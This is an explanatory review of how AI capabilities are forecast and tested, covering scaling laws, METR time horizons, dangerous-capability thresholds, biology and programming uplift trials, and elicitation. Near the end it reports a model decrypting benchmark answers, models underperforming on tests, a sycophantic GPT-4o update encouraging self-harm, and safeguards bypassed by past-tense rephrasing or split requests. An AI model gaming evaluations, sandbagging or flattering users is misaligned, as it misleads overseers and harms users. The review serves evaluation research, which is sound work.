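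They found a similar split in a real language model. They took a Qwen model with half a billion weights, scrambled its top layers and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with 10% examination questions. Some of the retrained models scored close to zero on MMLU because they couldn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer, while the others did at least as well as guessing. All the retrained versions of a model three times as large also reached at least that level. Much of the jump here came from learning the answer format.

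If success on some task depends partly on the random seed, the best possible forecast for a single training run is a probability of success and an expected score if the run succeeds. Zhao and colleagues could estimate both because their networks took little compute to train. Training a frontier model 200 times isn't feasible, and no one has shown that the seed also divides runs of that size into successes and failures.

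Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of models on public leaderboards. This is evidence against jumps being common, though pooling many model families would also blur a jump that comes at a different size in each. Berti and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which Gu and others mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them even after seeing each fact thousands of times, and the transition was visible in the loss itself. A smooth average loss therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth loss on every kind of text.

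### Capability has no scale with equal units

Gregory Lewis, who worked as a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, raised a more basic difficulty in August 2026. Calling progress sudden or gradual requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of capability, just as each degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. Lewis argued that AI has no such scale. Test scores can rank models, but they give little indication of how far apart the models are. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better.

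More elaborate measures have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number by assuming that the score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. A different curve could fit the data about as well but would change the gaps between models' scores on the index. Lewis thought the bigger problem was that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer tests separate models more finely, steady progress will look like acceleration.

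A model's time horizon, as published by the evaluator METR, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update would have added more capability than the whole previous history of computing. Lewis also found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's set of tasks. The same results therefore rise steadily when plotted as scores but more and more steeply when plotted in minutes.

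This weakens both sides' claims about shape. In the ten-token example, the exact score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power, so the two columns carry the same information, and neither is the true shape of the ability. Wei and colleagues therefore can't infer from a steep curve that the model itself changed abruptly, nor can Schaeffer and colleagues rule out an abrupt change because a curve is gentle. Findings that don't depend on equal units are safer. A score that stays flat at chance and then rises will do so however the axis is stretched, so the threshold at a loss of 2.2 is better evidence than the steepness of any curve.

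Lewis's argument is weaker against forecasts about a particular task. The share of attempted break-ins that succeed is a frequency, and a rise from 10% to 20% adds as many successes per hundred attempts as a rise from 60% to 70%. Someone calculating risk can use that frequency without judging how much more capable the model has become. They can't use a general capability index in the same way until someone has shown how the index relates to successful attacks.

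### What a finer score can predict

The argument from metrics shows that a small model's low score on exact answers is weak evidence that a larger model will also fail, and that a sudden jump in scores is weak evidence that the jump was unpredictable. A developer worried about a particular ability can use many more test questions, record partial progress and track the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. These methods may provide a warning that a pass-or-fail score would have hidden.

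That only works if someone can say what partial progress looks like. CSET's example is a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, which the experimenters then scored. Such a plan has no obvious equivalent of counting wrong digits. A measure that rises smoothly, such as the share of technical terms a model uses correctly, might have nothing to do with whether the plan would work.

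Changing the metric also only works for abilities that someone has thought to test. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) observe in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that some researchers use "emergent" to mean a sudden jump, while others use it for any ability that nobody trained the model to have. A different metric can turn a sudden jump into a gradual improvement, but it can't reveal an ability that nobody has tested, and nobody had thought to test models on predicting reoffending until Ganguli's team tried it.

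## How well task performance and the pace of progress have been forecast

When people know which ability to test, they can check how predictable it is by comparing forecasts with results. Some researchers forecast a model's scores from smaller models or from early in its own training. Others extend the trend in released models to estimate when an ability will arrive, but this doesn't show which model will have it.

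### Why task scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. The scoring program converts a model's loss on the right answer into a score in several steps, and the relationship with scale weakened at each step. Multiple-choice tests look like the easiest case to forecast, because a program can read off the probability that a model gives to each option.

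Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 40%. If the other three get 20% each, the model answers correctly. If one of them gets 45%, the model picks that one instead. A forecaster who predicted the 40% exactly would still have to predict how the model will divide the other 60% among the three wrong options as it grows. The Brier score is smoother than accuracy but also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer's team thought that scaling laws for the wrong options might be possible, because their probabilities vary together with that of the right one.

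Many tasks have no simple trend to extend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks that another team had used to test a range of models. On 18 (39%), scores improved along a smooth, predictable curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The results also depended on the experimental set-up. A second team tested ten of the same tasks and found a different trend in three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first team's results but followed a clean curve in the second's. The teams offered different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On another test, the second team saw no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% therefore describes one set of experiments,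 and better methods might raise it. It also comes from fitting curves to known scores rather than from forecasts.

### Forecasts checked against results

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast other networks' scores instead of searching for the right formula. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion weights. For each new run, it predicted the scores for the last 80% of training from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to about 256,000 separate words of text.

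Over 66 tasks, the network's forecasts had an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network also gave a range for each forecast. These ranges should have contained 80% of the actual scores, and they contained 77.6%. The network still beat the S-shaped curve on models of up to 12 billion weights and on 13 tasks that the researchers had kept out of its training.

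Scores in these runs didn't vary much, so an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from earlier runs would have given an error of only 3.9 points. Each forecast also covered at most a fivefold increase in training.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) forecast further ahead in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They reasoned that a model that can't yet solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's solution. So they ran worked solutions through a model and measured, for example, how often the next word was among its five best guesses. Using copies of one model saved during the first 6% of its training, they forecast its final scores on ten multiple-choice tests, about 18 times further into training.

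The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. It ranged from 0.1 points on MMLU to 6.9 on the science test OpenBookQA, where the forecast from computing power happened to be almost exact. These results come from a single model with 7 billion weights. The team didn't forecast scores on harder reasoning tests or on tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools.

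Dangerous uses mostly require a model to produce something, such as a working program, rather than choose from a list. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, came closer to this by forecasting how many maths problems a model with 12 billion weights would solve. They fitted

−ln(pass rate) = E + K/C^α

to cheaper models of the same family. The pass rate is the chance of solving a problem in a set number of attempts, C is computing power, and E, K and α are fitted constants. Forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a model within a factor of about 100 of the target's computing power. The remaining error was then about 10% of the logarithm. For a model that actually solves 5% of the problems, the forecast could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%.

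These studies follow one model or one family. Zhang and colleagues instead asked how well the best models built with a given amount of computing power would score after all their later training. They used thousands of models from public leaderboards to draw a curve that 98% of scores should fall below, then checked it against models from the following three months. On four of six tests, the share below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. The check wasn't very demanding, because even a flat line that ignored computing power missed by only 3.6 points on average over all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the curve. It also covered only amounts of computing power that the earlier models had already covered.

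Competition maths was the main exception, as newer models kept scoring above the curve. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best attainable score rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on computing power alone would have missed most of that improvement, because model size stayed the same.

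None of these studies forecast a dangerous ability, and those that predicted a particular model's scores covered models with at most 12 billion weights. Zhang's team fitted curves to frontier models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only to see which shape matched best. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss and also, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power, closely predicted how well it would do on a set of programming problems. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on a test where larger models had been doing worse.

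### How METR measures a time horizon

Outsiders rarely have the training data that these methods need, so they mostly extend trends in released models. Many use METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR first has people with relevant expertise do each task and records how long they take. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and all involved software or research. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

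P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be 15 minutes in this example.

METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

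### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the time horizon of the best models in March 2025 at around 50 minutes. That horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time were all shorter.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
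| March 2025, for models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| August 2025, for that year's models | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| January 2026, for models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The August figure comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the others come from METR. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

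Extending the seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 would have given a time horizon of about 6 hours by November 2026, which is too low by a factor of more than four. A doubling time of four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned as the possible rate for 2024, gives about 27 hours, and that matches the measured value. The exact match is partly luck, since the tasks had changed. But growth stayed roughly exponential, and the large error in the first forecast came from using the wrong rate.

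A single model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's collection had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the upper end of the interval depended on a handful of tasks. For many of the long tasks, METR had estimated the human time rather than measured it.

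### Objections to the trend

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may be based on a few people's attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), redoes the analysis with that uncertainty included. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than other experts by as much as experts usually differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%.

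The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models probably passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in roughly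 the two years before March 2025, which may account for some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. It can't account for the fast growth since then, because difficulty rose steadily again above 30 minutes.

METR's tasks are unlike most real work, which is a more serious objection for anyone calculating risk. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. It compared the companies' 80% horizons with the horizons expected from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

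Critics replied that the index may be a poor stand-in for a measured horizon, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Either problem would exaggerate the gap, though only a large error would explain the full factor of 33.

METR's November tests also included tasks that a program can't score automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 3.6-month doubling time comes mostly from software tasks with checkable answers.

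### The record of forecasters

People who follow these trends closely have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would bring the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before, but the horizon did not reach eight hours by then.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is closer to the original forecast. The forecasts and the estimate aren't directly comparable, because Cotra had the older tasks in mind and doubted that METR could make new ones long enough to measure the true figure.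 If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by November, so the new tasks may give lower estimates.

Some gains in performance could hardly have been predicted by extrapolating from earlier scores. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The set-up also made a large difference, since Astra scored 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

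Forecasts of broader milestones moved sharply earlier in the same month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that all the update's authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). By contrast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that November.

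The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Five days earlier, METR had published such an estimate for Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR put progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. If the estimate is right, trends from years when people did nearly all the research are a poor guide to the next few years.

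### The error passed on to a risk calculation

Suppose an analyst wants to know when models will have a 50% chance of completing an attack that takes a skilled person 200 hours. That is almost three doublings from 27 hours, which would take about 10 months at the November rate and 20 at the March 2025 rate. If the measured horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only about four months at the faster rate, because a factor of 2.3 is little more than one doubling.

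The forecast depends far more on whether the horizon applies outside the test. If models' horizons in real attacks are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, the analyst has to add five doublings, or another 18 months at the faster rate. The estimate then ranges from about six months to well over two years, or longer if progress on real work is slower.

Forecasts of scores have a different weakness, because their errors matter more when success rates are low. The best methods were off by an average of 2 or 3 percentage points over a 5- to 18-fold increase in training. That is accurate enough to predict whether a model will score 60% or 70% on a science test. But if a model would succeed in 1% of attempted attacks and the forecast is 3%, the analyst will expect three times as many victims as there would be. An equal error in the other direction could make the forecast zero, and the analyst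 might then leave the attack out of the calculation.

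## What tests before release establish

Developers test a finished model partly to show that it lacks a particular dangerous ability, so that they can release it without extra protection.

### The rule-out argument

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testers first name a threat, such as criminals using the model to break into a hospital's computers. They can't test a real attack, so they design a proxy task, a safe exercise that needs similar skills, such as breaking into a practice network. Then they try to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, the company holds back the release or adds protection. If the model fails despite the testers' best efforts, they conclude that it wouldn't be much use in a real break-in.

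That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The testers have named every serious threat.
2. A model can't give the help that a threat requires unless it can do the proxy task.
3. If the model could do the proxy task, it would have done it in the tests.
4. The model failed the proxy task in the tests.

The argument is valid, so any doubt must concern its premises. The test result supports only the last premise, and doubts about the first three accumulate. If testers are 90% sure of each of those three, and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 73% sure that all three are true (0.9³). If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the tests would no longer be a good reason to think so.

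Developers also want a warning before they build a dangerous model, partly because someone could steal it before its release. They therefore test for precursors, which are simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably be able to write ordinary programs before it can hide malicious code in complicated ones. These tests give enough warning only if the dangerous ability depends on the precursor and appears long enough after it.

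| Assumption | Evidence that can support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have named every serious threat | Work with specialists, records of past attacks | An attacker, or the model itself, finds a route that nobody listed |
| The harm requires the skill in the proxy task | Expert analysis, experiments with people | There is another way to cause the harm |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Tests with better prompts, tools and further training | Users later find a better method |
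| Precursors give enough warning | Scaling laws, trends across released models | Both abilities arrive together, or progress outruns the testing schedule |

Scaling laws and time horizons are therefore useful mainly for estimating how much warning a company will have before a dangerous ability appears. Suppose a company treats success on 10-hour tasks as a precursor of a dangerous ability that requires success on 80-hour tasks. Going from 10 hours to 80 takes three doublings of the time horizon, or 21 months at the rate METR measured in March 2025 but less than 11 at the rate it measured in November 2026. If the company tests every six months and needs another six to build safeguards, it could take 12 months to respond after the precursor appears, which is soon enough at the earlier rate but too late at the later one.

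Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that developers might be able to justify the first three premises for misuse by people. Testers can work with specialists who know how attackers think, and can give themselves advantages that most attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart saw no way yet to justify the premises for a model that causes harm on its own initiative, since it might find routes that no human would think of. They also saw no way to show in advance that precursors will give enough warning.

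Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to stop development of high-risk systems if the defence is inadequate. They also held that nobody can currently defend some of the assumptions, so their proposal is close to a call for a halt now. A regulator could accept their list of assumptions but set a lower standard of proof.

Established safety standards require a manufacturer to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers' practice with these standards and reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

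To test how far AI helps people make biological weapons, researchers use harmless procedures as proxies, which they can't validate by comparing them with the real task. According to Bengio and colleagues, a study using the real task could break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results could itself be dangerous.

### When models pass

Failure on a well-chosen proxy task is more informative than a pass, because the harm requires the skill that the task tests but may also require much else. Similarly, cooking from a French recipe requires being able to read it, but also knowing how to cook.

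In 2025, leading models began to pass tests related to biological weapons, and developers could no longer rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. Companies had planned for this by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they would add safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such plans that year, which differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

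Bengio and colleagues describe how three companies applied their plans. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as having "high" capability, although it had no definitive evidence that they did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's tests hadn't shown that the model had reached the threshold, but the company couldn't rule out that more testing would. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to set off Google DeepMind's early warning for chemical and biological risks. The added safeguards included filters that check users' requests and the models' answers.

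These releases are the best argument for testing. The tests gave the companies a reason to act before the public had the models, without anyone having to calculate the probability of an attack. A false alarm means some biologists get an unhelpful answer, while a missed danger could kill many people, so adding filters makes sense even when the evidence is weak. Even Barnett and Thiergart thought developers should probably run such tests when they can't justify the tests' assumptions.

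Nobody knows how many attacks an AI model's filters have prevented, if any. Users can sometimes get round safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run it without the filters, and the developer can't recall it.

Even people with access to a company's private data can find it hard to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

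### Saturation

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. It then can't rule out a danger that depends on the skill it tests, or distinguish strong models from much stronger ones.

Suppose the hardest tasks in a collection take people eight hours, and β in the formula for the time horizon is 1. A model with a time horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 83% of those tasks, and one with a horizon of 80 hours on 91%. If there are only 20 such tasks and each model tries each one once, luck alone typically shifts a score by about 8 percentage points, so a tester could easily miss that one model's horizon was twice as long as the other's.

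By early 2026, even the revised set of tasks used to measure the time horizon was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it had become very hard to tell different levels of ability apart.

Models now approach or exceed expert level on many of the tests that developers use for biological and chemical risk. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Harder questions would distinguish between models again, but wouldn't by themselves show how much a model helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

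### From scores to use

Bengio and colleagues give reasons for the evaluation gap, the difference between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the world. Many tests don't measure what they claim to. For instance, a model may use a shortcut to find the right option on a multiple-choice test. Some models also do worse in tests than they could, so a test that finds nothing dangerous would be weaker evidence of safety.

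Models with good scores can also fail in use. In one experiment, researchers trained models to sound warmer and found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the original models to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores were similar. In another study, models with strong scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

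Testers can't foresee every way people will use a model. Researchers got past one kind of safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

Researchers can measure the gap directly by giving a model to some people and not to others and comparing how well they do at the same task. The difference, called the model's uplift, can be large when the task is itself a test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a range of problems to solve on a computer. With models, participants were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

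The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. A test of the model alone may therefore overstate how much it helps novices, which is a safer error than understating it. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. Few of them used Claude Opus 4, the model that Anthropic had released under stricter protections.

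### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters meant to stop dangerous requests.

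Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five standard procedures that together stood in for making a virus. They had no instructor and no written protocol. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core procedures. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models, or about 21 people, and 12% without.

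The trial is much stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted uplift. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), which is inside that range. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

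Other measures suggested a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people succeeded in the group with AI models than in the other group. Those with models learned to grow cells about six days sooner on average, and 69% succeeded at it, compared with 55% of the others. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main comparison.

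The team had chosen the models partly for their high scores on biology tests, and several were also used in the study by Zhang and Knight's team. The results may differ because the studies involved different kinds of work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the core procedures, and novices may not have known enough to notice. But 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong, so more skilled users might have benefited more.

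The results lower a risk analyst's estimate of how much a mid-2025 model helped a novice working alone. They provide little evidence about how much it would help a trained biologist, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree over whether AI mainly helps novices or experts. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because both models and people's skill in using them improve.

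### Programmers and their own code

Test results and expert opinion both suggested that AI would greatly benefit software development. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) checked this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or forbidden.

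| Source | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | |
| Programmers' own forecast | −24% | |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

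On these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, while the programmers had expected 76. Even after finishing, they believed that AI had saved them time. Becker's team found evidence that five of the 21 possible explanations they examined had contributed to the slowdown. The projects had high standards and averaged more than a million lines of code, whereas tests of AI's programming ability mostly use small, self-contained problems that a program can mark. The researchers didn't conclude that AI would slow down programmers elsewhere.

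The slowdown is less certain than it first appeared. *Counting the Bandages*, a reanalysis published in 2026, used a method suited to small samples and got an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. The forecasts still fall far outside that interval, and both the experts' predictions and the users' own impressions would have been badly wrong as measures of uplift.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Both estimates now suggested that AI saved time, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considered the results unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said that they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason, so it was losing the tasks on which AI helped most. One programmer avoided submitting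 tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

In May 2026, METR also published a survey that asked people how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work (METR 2026). It called surveys a useful addition to other evidence, but a flawed one, because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The programmers in the first trial, for example, had misjudged even the direction of the effect.

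Experiments with people are also slow compared with the pace of new releases. Two of the companies in the laboratory trial released new models before its eight weeks were over, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. An eight-week trial would have taken up most of that interval, and recruiting participants and analysing the results would have taken more time.

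## The gap between what tests bring out and what a model can do

A test only shows what a model did with one set of instructions, one set of tools and a limited amount of time. A model that fails might succeed with a different set-up, so a score is normally a lower bound on what it can do. Testers who want to rule out a dangerous ability therefore have to assume that if the model could do the proxy task, it would have done it in the tests. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, further training and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but a given test did not bring out.

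*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. By this definition, one successful prompt proves that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one would require trying every reasonable prompt, which nobody can do.

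Scores can also be too high. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model got it by doing the task.

Likewise, users may meet worse behaviour than any that testers saw. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests did not reveal how strongly an update to GPT-4o flattered its users, and the released model encouraged some of them in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In a competition that Zou and colleagues described the same year, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

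### Getting more from a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put improvements to finished models on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Until then, researchers had mostly measured these improvements one technique at a time. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with a calculator as a model trained with computing power C′ would do without one, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

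One of their examples used maths word problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a copy of the model, further trained to judge solutions, picked the best. This beat the version with 175 billion weights, which had no such help. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training computing power by more than 26.

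| Source of the gain | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Computing power per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar, among others | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Further training | Training on carefully cleaned maths and science papers | About 5 on two easier tests, over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |
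| More computing time per answer | Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agents | A program that has the model try, check and revise its work | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |

Prompting takes the fewest resources of these methods, and small details of a prompt can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Tools mostly make up for particular weaknesses. A calculator, for example, helps only with tasks that involve arithmetic.

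Further training on the right material can improve a model a great deal. Standard text-cleaning programs often strip the mathematical symbols out of scientific papers. One team kept the symbols and trained a model with 8 billion weights on the papers. This model outscored one with 540 billion weights on the two hardest tests.

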